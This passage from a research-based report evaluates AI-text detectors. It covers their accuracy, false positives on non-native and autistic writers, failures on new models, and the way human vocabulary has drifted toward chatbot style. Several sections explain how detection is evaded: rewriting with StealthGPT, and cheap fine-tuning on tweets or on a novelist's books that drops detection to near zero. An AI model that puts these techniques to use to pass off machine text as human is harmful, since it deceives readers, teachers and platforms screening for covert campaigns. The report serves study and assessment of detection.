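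The overall figures also depend heavily on the novels, which make up half the corpus and all date from before 2000. Some excerpts contain no full stops, so a standard readability formula puts the average human excerpt at grade 45, while the models' versions average between 8 and 10. Almost any detector should be able to tell those apart. The results for news and reviews are more useful, but the samples are smaller. Even for the whole corpus, zero errors in 1,992 texts are consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15%. The paper also tests a false positive cap of 0.01%, which is too low to verify with a sample of this size. Under that cap, Pangram wrongly flagged one human passage, a rate of 0.05%.

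Passages of under 50 words were harder to classify. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human ones as AI, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. GPTZero missed 44% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%, but those percentages imply a sample of only nine passages. Some of the short AI texts are also odd. In one that the paper prints, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke, which is a poor test of whether a detector can recognise an imitation of a blog post. Rewriting the AI texts with StealthGPT, a program sold for evading detectors, raised GPTZero's miss rate to between 26% and 77%, but Pangram's never exceeded 5%.

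The paper by Jabarian and Imas has two versions, whose tables contain the same figures. The August 2025 version first reports results for cutoffs tuned on the test texts, which it calls "detector-optimized". The September version starts with measures that need no tuned cutoff. It calls the tuned cutoffs "Youden-optimized" because they maximise Youden's statistic (the detection rate minus the false positive rate), and uses "detector-optimized" for the companies' own undisclosed cutoffs. The meaning of a "detector-optimized" error rate therefore depends on which version it came from.

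### Experienced human readers

People can also detect chatbot text with enough practice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers through the freelancing website Upwork. Five often used chatbots for writing or editing and four did not. The texts were 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the rest. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one.

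All nine readers judged the first 60 articles. The four without much experience caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were almost guessing, though they rated themselves as fairly confident. The five experienced readers caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Only those five judged the other 240 articles. Across all 300, their majority vote mistook one AI article, written by o1-pro, for human writing and was right about the rest.

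Russell and colleagues recruited four of the experienced readers because their backgrounds resembled that of one reader who had done very well on the first batch, so the result is closer to an upper limit on human accuracy than to an estimate for everyone who uses ChatGPT. Individual readers were also less reliable than the group's vote. One caught only 17% of the plain o1-pro articles because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles as AI-written.

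Readers explained every decision, mentioning vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. Inexperienced readers tended to suspect any fancy word, while experienced ones knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Experienced readers also noticed lists of exactly three things, and quotations in which every expert talked the same way. One reader looked for names typical of chatbots, a useful clue because 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included someone named Emily or Sarah. The readers' different habits help explain why their majority vote was so accurate. If five readers were each right 93% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 99.7% of the time.

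On the same articles, Pangram's standard detector caught 98% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero caught 85% and wrongly flagged 0.7%. It did well on articles by GPT-4o and Claude but caught only 77% of those o1-pro wrote from a plain prompt, and fewer than half of those o1-pro wrote with instructions to avoid known signs of AI. Pangram and GPTZero gave the study free access to their detectors, and the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy helped fund it.

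### Tests on the models of 2026

Detectors can still identify text from newer chatbots. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither detector made a mistake. With 200 texts of each kind, the true error rates could still be as high as 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* ranked seven detectors by their accuracy at fixed cutoffs. Pangram came first with 0.982, followed by GPTZero with 0.909, while Originality.ai and an open detector called ImBD tied at 0.897. Originality.ai flagged too much human text in this test, but Jabarian and Imas had found that it missed too much AI text at the same nominal cutoff, so a ranking from one collection of texts may not hold for another.

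The largest recent test, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), evaluated current versions of detectors on 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing, with texts averaging 751 words. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. One author works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, whose model also did very well.

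That model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is a general chatbot rather than a specialised detector. Desai and colleagues gave it each text and asked who wrote it. It also caught 97% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged one human text. This approach used to work badly. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 was right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. A chatbot can also give reasons, though some are unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes said a text must be human because it mentioned a date before 2022. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

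The datasets are public, so both the chatbots and Pangram may have been trained on some of the texts. Desai and colleagues therefore added 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data. Accuracy on these stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI", so results also depend on how researchers count verdicts in between. The research institute Epoch AI counts "mixed" as a miss when a machine wrote the whole text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for both detectors' "AI" labels. When its researchers also counted "mixed" labels and GPTZero's lower-confidence verdicts as false positives, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold. A university that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating therefore cannot rely on the false positive rate for "AI" labels.

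### What happens when a new model comes out

A detector that learns from examples may have no examples from a newly released model. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 on 100 scientific abstracts from 2010 and on versions that GPT-5.4 wrote in March 2026, shortly after its release. Pangram labelled all the human abstracts correctly, but it labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's as fully human. By May, version 3.3.2 did much better on the GPT-5.4 abstracts. Pangram (2026) lists improved detection of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 among the changes in version 3.3. *Hitting a Moving Target* assumes that the company had added text from GPT-5.4 to its training data.

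Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then expanded those into a new abstract. The researchers trained their own classifiers on the results and set each cutoff to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

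A classifier trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. A classifier trained only on earlier models from the same company still caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors in the study. But it caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. These two models also differed the most from their predecessors in vocabulary. Accuracy therefore fell suddenly when a company changed how its models write, rather than declining steadily as the classifier aged.

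Keeping the old classifiers and adding a new one for each model increases the number of human abstracts wrongly flagged as AI-written. If 23 classifiers each wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts independently, together they would flag about 21%. In practice their mistakes overlapped, but together they still flagged 11.9%. A single classifier trained on a mixture of text from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

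Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, which the AI conference NeurIPS used to screen some submissions in 2026. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Four free detectors, including Binoculars, missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites.

These miss rates are far higher than the 3% that Desai and colleagues found for Pangram 4.1, but the tests differ. The abstracts are short, they follow a strict format, and their content came from people. Pangram also retired version 3.3.2 in September 2026. Still, neither the format nor the human content alone seems to explain the misses, because Pangram caught most of GPT-5's rewrites of the same kind of abstract. A detector can therefore miss most of one model's text even if its average accuracy is high.

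False positives have been rare in these tests, but most of the human texts are old. Researchers prefer writing from before ChatGPT because they can be sure that people wrote it. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after every model in their study was released. Of the articles that Pangram classified as human, the chatbots flagged between 0.5% and 5% as AI-written, but because the articles are recent, nobody knows which of those flags were mistakes.

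Detectors can still easily distinguish chatbots' default prose from the human writing in the collections tested, even though chatbots have improved enormously since Sadasivan et al. made their argument in 2023. Pangram 4.1's results imply a total variation distance of about 0.97 or more between the AI and human texts that Desai and colleagues used.

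## How detectors fare on unusual models and unusual writers

Detectors such as Pangram 4.1 are highly accurate on text that chatbots write in their default style and on the kinds of human writing that researchers often collect. But a user can change a chatbot's style by training it on other text, and many people write in ways that are rare in those collections. Detectors do much worse on some of this text, although newer ones have corrected some of the early failures.

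### Chatbots trained further on tweets

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a chosen set of examples. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, used it to make chatbots write like people on Twitter. They trained copies of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small post-trained Llama models on 800 or 2,000 tweets from 2019. Training each copy cost at most $26 and took no more than about three hours.

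For comparison, the researchers collected 11,000 tweets that people posted before March 2022 on 11 divisive topics, including Brexit and abortion. GPT-4o summarised each tweet's topic and stance, and every model then wrote a casual tweet from the summary. The detectors judged equal numbers of human and machine tweets, so guessing would be right half the time. The team also recruited 250 people online to judge tweets by GPT-4o or its fine-tuned copy.

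| Judge | Accuracy, original GPT-4o | Accuracy, GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, default cutoff | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Detector trained on that model's own tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Tweets are shorter than the texts most detectors are meant for, but GPTZero detected the original GPT-4o's tweets well. Those were longer than people's tweets, so length probably explains part of the drop in detection after fine-tuning. Dawkins and colleagues also measured differences in style on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither people nor the model tended to use a feature more. Fine-tuning reduced GPT-4o's excess of emojis from 0.92 to 0.05 and its excess of contractions from 0.39 to about zero. It overcorrected the model's use of hashtags, from more than people's to less.

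The 71.6% result shows that the fine-tuned tweets still differed from human ones. If a detector were right that often about both human and machine tweets, and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 25 tweets from one account would be right about 99% of the time. But this detector was trained on the fine-tuned model's tweets, and someone running a covert campaign would have no reason to label and share such tweets. A detector trained on the original GPT-4o's tweets classified the fine-tuned model's tweets correctly only 50.5% of the time.

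Dawkins and colleagues conclude that examples from related fine-tuned models are a poor substitute for examples from the target model itself. For GPT-4o, however, they worked fairly well. Detectors trained on tweets from the other fine-tuned GPT models reached 66% to 69%, compared with 72% for detectors trained on GPT-4o's own tweets. But all these models had learned from the same collection of tweets, and an investigator would have to guess what a suspect's model had learned from.

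### Chatbots trained further on books

Longer literary text gives a detector more evidence, but fine-tuning had a similar effect there. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, mostly from leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts by the author being imitated.

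The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the passage. They left the passages that the test asked for out of the training data, and checked that the models had not reproduced the books word for word.

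The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table's shares for prompted text follow from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Measure | Prompted chatbots | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Writers chose the AI text for quality | 27% | 58% |
| Writers chose the AI text for likeness to the author | 29% | 74% |
| General readers chose the AI text for quality | 57% | 70% |
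| General readers chose the AI text for likeness to the author | 51% | 80% |
| Pangram flagged the AI text | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero flagged the AI text | 91% | 0% |

The test used only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model, so Pangram's 3% detection rate means it flagged one text out of 30, and the true rate could be as high as 17%. Even that would be a very large drop from 97%. Pangram flagged none of the writers' own excerpts.

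Clichés explain part of the change in the writers' preferences. With prompted text, the writers tended to reject the excerpts that Pangram scored as most AI-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal in an experiment of the same design. Expert judges preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted chatbots, but chose the AI text 62% of the time after fine-tuning. In the 2025 paper, training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81.

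These experiments changed the training text but kept the same underlying model, and the style changed. The recognisable chatbot style is therefore not a necessary result of producing text one token at a time, or of GPT-4o's design. Consistent with this, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* reports that commercial detectors rarely flag base models' text.

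Training data may also explain why some companies' models resemble each other. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text, it was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But none of the chatbots they tested identified more than 35% of texts from eight other developers. The chatbots usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. The researchers suggest that some developers may have trained their models on the output of others.

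Asking a chatbot to imitate a style has a smaller effect on detection than fine-tuning. Epoch AI gave three chatbots five passages by a known writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed 10%, 11% and 18% of these imitations, compared with at most 1% of texts from a plain request. They missed 24% to 29% of the scientific imitations but only 1% to 5% of the fiction. Scientific papers follow stricter conventions, so a writer's samples may leave a chatbot less room for its usual style.

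### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

A detector can also fail on an ordinary chatbot when the kind of document changes. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) collected 12,000 human-written texts: scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. They had seven chatbots write matching texts using six kinds of prompt. They removed giveaways such as "Certainly!" and bulleted lists, then trained a separate detector for each combination of chatbot, prompt and kind of text.

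The detectors were almost always right about new texts from the combination they were trained on. When the kind of text changed, accuracy fell as low as 57%, the result for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news. A change of prompt usually mattered less, except when the new prompt included three human-written examples, which lowered accuracy to between 80% and 89%.

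Xia and colleagues tested 80 features of language as possible causes. Accuracy across kinds of text correlated at only about 0.3 with changes in the use of the passive, which is common in abstracts. Even that correlation was not significant after correcting for the number of features tested. The detectors had probably learned combinations of writing habits that separate human from machine text in one genre but not in another.

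In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on RAID, a large public collection covering eight kinds of text. They tested these detectors on RAID and two other collections, CHEAT (academic abstracts) and M4 (which includes informal Reddit posts). They also tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which need no labelled training texts.

| Detector | Accuracy, RAID | Accuracy, CHEAT | Accuracy, M4 | Human texts flagged, RAID | Human texts flagged, CHEAT | Human texts flagged, M4 |
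|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 95.3% | 76.8% | 66.4% | 11.8% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| GAN-BERT classifier | 95.7% | 83.6% | 76.1% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 21.5% |
| The team's own classifier | 96.0% | 97.8% | 50.8% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Binoculars | 82.8% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 34.6% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The trained classifiers made opposite kinds of errors. On CHEAT, the BERT classifier caught 99% of the AI abstracts but flagged almost half of the human ones. On M4, the team's own classifier flagged few human texts but caught only 4% of the AI ones. An institution that used either detector on a new kind of document could not know in advance whether to expect false accusations or missed AI text.

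Sandhan and colleagues report higher accuracy on CHEAT than on RAID for Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and their own classifier, which contradicts their statement that every method did worse outside RAID. Fast-DetectGPT improved mainly because it labelled nearly everything human, and half of the CHEAT texts were human-written, compared with about a third of the RAID test texts.

The paper concludes that a universal detector is infeasible, but that goes too far because it tested only five methods, none of them commercial. Companies train their detectors on many kinds of text, and Pangram 4.1 did well across the 24 datasets that Desai and colleagues used, although it may have seen some of them in training. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of the machine-written texts in a non-English collection. In the same study, Pangram 4 flagged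 only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

### Essays by non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfair false positives comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

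*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, attributes the difference to perplexity. The essays that all seven detectors flagged were significantly more predictable than the rest. People writing in a second language often know fewer alternatives to a common word. In the invented corpus, "show" follows "The results" 60% of the time. A learner who always chose "show" would average 0.74 bits of surprise, a perplexity of about 1.7, while a writer who varied the verb as the corpus does would average 1.3 bits, a perplexity of about 2.5. A detector that flags text with a perplexity below 2 would flag only the learner.

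The two groups of essays also differed in topic, age and purpose, so the comparison alone could not show that vocabulary was responsible. Liang and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT to change the vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after it replaced words with ones a native speaker might choose, and more of the American essays after it simplified their words. The TOEFL essays looked more human to these detectors after an AI had edited them, which is strong evidence that the detectors were measuring predictability rather than authorship.

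### What later tests found

Current open detectors give very different results. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to Wordvice, an academic editing company where Jeong works. A native speaker had edited each manuscript, so the researchers could compare two versions with the same author and content. The table shows results for five of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022.

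| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, a simple measure of predictability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A rate near 100% probably means that the default cutoff doesn't suit academic prose, whoever wrote it. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show how much writing in a second language contributed to any of the rates. Binoculars had a near-zero rate, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that it also missed more than two-thirds of the abstracts rewritten by each model.

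Editing by a native speaker reduced MAGE's false positives on non-native prose but increased those of Fast-DetectGPT, which measures predictability. Under the simplest version of the 2023 explanation, non-native prose looks machine-like only because it is too predictable, so editing should have reduced false positives for both detectors. One likely reason for the increase is that learners also make mistakes and use unusual phrases, which are hard for a language model to predict. Correcting them can make the text more predictable, even if the editor also adds more varied words.

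Pangram has published much lower false-positive rates for its own detector. Its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives no false positives on the 91 TOEFL essays, none on 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% on 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia. The larger collections are better evidence, because a detector with a true rate of up to about 3% could still flag none of 91 essays. In Pangram's own comparison, Turnitin, which many universities use, wrongly flagged 1.4% of texts by non-native writers and 1.3% of those by native writers, while Pangram's detector flagged 0.02% and none.

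These figures suggest that the very large gap of 2023 is no longer typical of commercial detectors. But they come from a company that sells a detector, and independent tests of commercial detectors on new writing by non-native speakers are still scarce. The TOEFL essays have been public since 2023, so they are now a poor test of how a detector treats learners whose writing it has not seen. In the model card for *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the developers advise against relying on public benchmarks as a current measure, because companies can easily train on them. In their own tests, the false positive rate was 0.02% for academic writing in English and 0.17% (only one text out of 600) for academic writing that had gone through Google Translate.

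Other groups of writers have received less attention. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The differences were statistically significant, but the researchers could not confirm who was autistic, and the detector dates from 2019. Perplexity did not explain the gap, since it was slightly higher in the posts from autism forums. The detector flagged under 2% of these informal posts but 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts, so the kind of writing apparently mattered far more than the group.

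In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open detectors on more than 200,000 texts that varied by features such as dialect, age and education. They also had a model write a version of each text in the style of the same group. The main disparity was that the detectors missed more AI text when it imitated under-represented groups. This does not necessarily mean that students from those groups would face more false accusations.

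### Why detectors flagged the US Constitution

In July 2023, news outlets reported that several detectors had labelled the US Constitution AI-written. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) treats this as an extreme case of the perplexity problem that affects non-native writers. A learner's essay is predictable because it uses common words, even though the text is new to the model. The Constitution, however, is predictable despite its old-fashioned wording because it appears many times in the model's training data.

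Training rewards a model for memorising text that appears many times in its data. If a passage appears 1,000 times, making it one bit less surprising reduces the total loss by 1,000 bits, compared with one bit for an essay that appears once. The model may end up giving each correct next token a probability of 95%. The perplexity is then only about 1.05, and a simple detector will label the passage AI-written. Even Binoculars classified the US Constitution as machine-written.

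A teacher can recognise the Constitution, but the same problem could affect a student's essay that contains long quotations or standard legal wording. Pangram does not use perplexity, according to Epoch AI, but Masrour and colleagues list templated writing, reference sections, technical manuals and bulleted lists among the texts it is more likely to flag wrongly.

### Whether retraining solves the problem

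Detector companies reply that they can add the missing kinds of text to their training data, and this often works. Pangram (2026) reported that its May update was three times better at detecting GPT-5.5 Pro and more than four times better at detecting Claude Opus 4.7, but it didn't give the underlying rates. Sandhan and colleagues improved their own classifier's results on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with only 25 examples from each model.

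People can also disguise machine text to make it harder to detect. Even so, The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught 98.8% of such text in the company's own tests.

Broad training data can help a detector recognise text from a model it was not trained on. Pangram's co-founder Bradley Emi reported that its detector correctly labelled 7,334 of 7,339 texts by two Llama 4 models, and credited the variety of AI writing in its training data. But an earlier version of the detector missed most rewrites by Meta's later Muse-Glimmer, so success with one new model does not ensure success with the next. Adding data can also make a detector less reliable. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) warns that combining training collections sometimes makes a detector rely on accidental differences between them that do not hold elsewhere.

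If retraining is what restores accuracy, a detector recognises text that resembles its examples of AI writing and has no general test for machine authorship. A verdict of "human" means the text does not look like the AI text the detector was trained on. False positives also depend on the training set. Pangram's technical report attributes the detector's perfect score on the TOEFL essays to the composition of that set, so the score does not show that the detector will be as accurate for writers whose kind of English is missing from it.

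A company that makes a detector can collect more essays from a neglected group of writers and buy access to a new public chatbot, but it can't get access to a model that someone has fine-tuned privately on one novelist's books. It could train its detector on many fine-tuned models of its own and hope that they share some traces with the private one. For tweets, this approach was most of the way to the accuracy of training on the exact model, but even the best possible result was only about 72% per tweet. Longer text should give a detector more to work with. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only existing detectors on their literary excerpts, so their results don't show how well a detector built for such models could do.

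## How human writing has moved towards model style

Most of the human writing in detector tests dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and published writing has changed since then. Some of the change comes from chatbots writing or editing the text, and some may come from people picking up chatbots' habits. Only the second affects what people write unaided, but the two look alike in word counts.

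### Counting surplus words

Researchers can measure the overall change without a detector. They project a word's frequency from its earlier trend, then compare the projection with how often the word actually appeared. The surplus is called excess vocabulary, after the "excess deaths" that statisticians calculated during the covid pandemic. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

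Suppose 20% of abstracts contained a certain word in 2021 and 21% in 2022. The trend predicts 23% for 2024. If the actual share is 28.2%, the surplus is 5.2 percentage points, the same as Kobak and colleagues found for "potential". If chatbots caused the surplus, people must have used them on at least 5.2% of the abstracts, because each abstract counts only once. The true share could be much higher, since a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding that word.

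Combining words raises this minimum. A set of 291 rarer style words had a surplus of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "notably", had a surplus of 13.4. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that chatbots had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Changing word fashions alone probably don't explain the increase, since no word had a surplus above one point from 2013 to 2019. The pandemic produced many surplus words, but almost all of them were about its subject matter, such as "respiratory". The surplus words of 2024 were almost all style words, two-thirds of them verbs.

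Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, tightened the calculation. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in a large collection of open-access papers contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33%. A chatbot can raise the count only by adding the word to an abstract that would otherwise have lacked it, and 67% of abstracts would have. Even if chatbots put "these" into everything they edited, they must have edited at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts. In general:

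AI-assisted share ≥ (observed share − projected share) / (1 − projected share)

The bound is close to the true value when nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one word from the set of words. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore searched for the set that gave the highest reliable bound. They estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. A full paper counts even if a chatbot edited only one paragraph. In random samples of 255 words, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

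These estimates depend on the projection of what people would have written unaided. If 40% of unaided abstracts would now contain "these", instead of 33%, the minimum falls from 25% to 17%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the projection becomes less reliable each year, because people may be copying chatbots' words or deliberately avoiding them. They expect both effects to be smaller than the effect of direct editing.

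### Edited and mixed text

Editing by a language model can produce this change directly. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. Plain words such as "use", "good" and "then" became less common, while "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common. Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022, using prompts like those their colleagues used. Many of the same changes appeared, which supports their view that AI use caused the shift. But these changes would also appear if authors had picked up GPT-3.5's vocabulary and used it in their own writing, and the comparison can't rule that out.

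How much a chatbot changes a writer's style depends on how heavily they use it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people without access. The large changes, including a 50% drop in pronouns, appeared in the essays of heavy users, who also said their essays sounded less like them.

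Researchers gave three chatbots 86 student essays from 2021, along with an expert's feedback. The chatbots cut pronouns and added adjectives even when asked for minimal edits, and they sometimes changed the argument too. In one case, a chatbot asked to fix the grammar changed an essay's claim about when America would be ready for self-driving cars. A detector that flags such an essay correctly identifies a chatbot's style, but a person wrote the first draft and made most of the argument. Text written by both people and AI is common. The paper cites a count by Pangram in which AI had written 21% of the peer reviews for a leading 2026 AI conference and had edited or partly written another 39%.

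Students' statistics reports have also moved towards model style. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) examined 1,619 reports written for one introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025 in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*. The assignment and the choice of four datasets stayed the same, so a change of topic can't explain the results. The students' style and choice of verbs moved towards those of four chatbots, most of all in the first and last fifths of the reports, roughly the introductions and conclusions. Students may have found those parts easiest to hand over to AI, but the researchers had no record of who used it.

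The students' style also moved towards that of statisticians in articles published from 2018 to 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues found a comparable shift in biomedical papers. Before ChatGPT, authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less than authors in English-speaking countries, but by 2025 the rates were nearly equal. Part of the apparent move towards AI style is therefore a move towards established professional English.

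### Speech as a test of adoption

Nobody can tell from a recent article alone whether its author chose the word "delve" or accepted it from a chatbot. Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have taken up such words themselves. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found that words such as "significant" had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in abstracts. However, speakers often prepare such talks in writing, possibly with a chatbot's help.

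Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. They listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that the speech was spontaneous. Of 20 words that chatbots overuse, 14 became more common and six became less common. Synonyms of those words showed no significant overall change.

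The published rates imply an average rise of about 16%. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but its test combines base-2 logarithms with an error formula for natural ones, and correcting this gives about 0.01. The mix of podcasts also changed, with *Lex Fridman* going from 21% of the words in the earlier period to 31% in the later one because its episodes grew longer. Use of "align" rose by 37%, perhaps partly because technology podcasts now talk more about aligning AI with human values.

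A much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), now covers podcasts up to April 2026. The researchers kept only episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges. They then trained software on people's ratings of hesitations, repetitions and corrections to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio. This filtering left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

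To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, they built a "synthetic control" for each word. This is a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen so that its frequency matched the word's before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to 44% above its control between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports. Twenty-eight of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most became more common. When they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, they found no such effect.

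They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed the pattern. Because of the random assignment, this is strong evidence that people pick up words from a chatbot, as they do from each other. The experiment took place in one session, so it does not show that people keep using the words for months.

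The podcast evidence is less conclusive, because a host can prepare questions with ChatGPT and then ask them in a natural voice. Still, the results make some adoption likely, though they suggest it is small compared with direct use of models. Kobak and colleagues found "delves" in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. Adoption by scientists at the podcasters' rate would explain less than 2% of that surplus. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that the share of articles from the publisher MDPI containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025, whereas "underscore" became less common in the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied.

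Adoption can also reverse. "Delve" peaked in podcasts around mid-2024 and then fell below its control, by 15% in science and technology and 35% in a general sample. By then many people knew it as a sign of AI, and newer GPT models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed above their controls. Writers avoid other signs too. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*, the journalism instructor Alex Mahadevan describes avoiding em dashes for fear that readers will suspect AI.

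### Whether writing has become less varied

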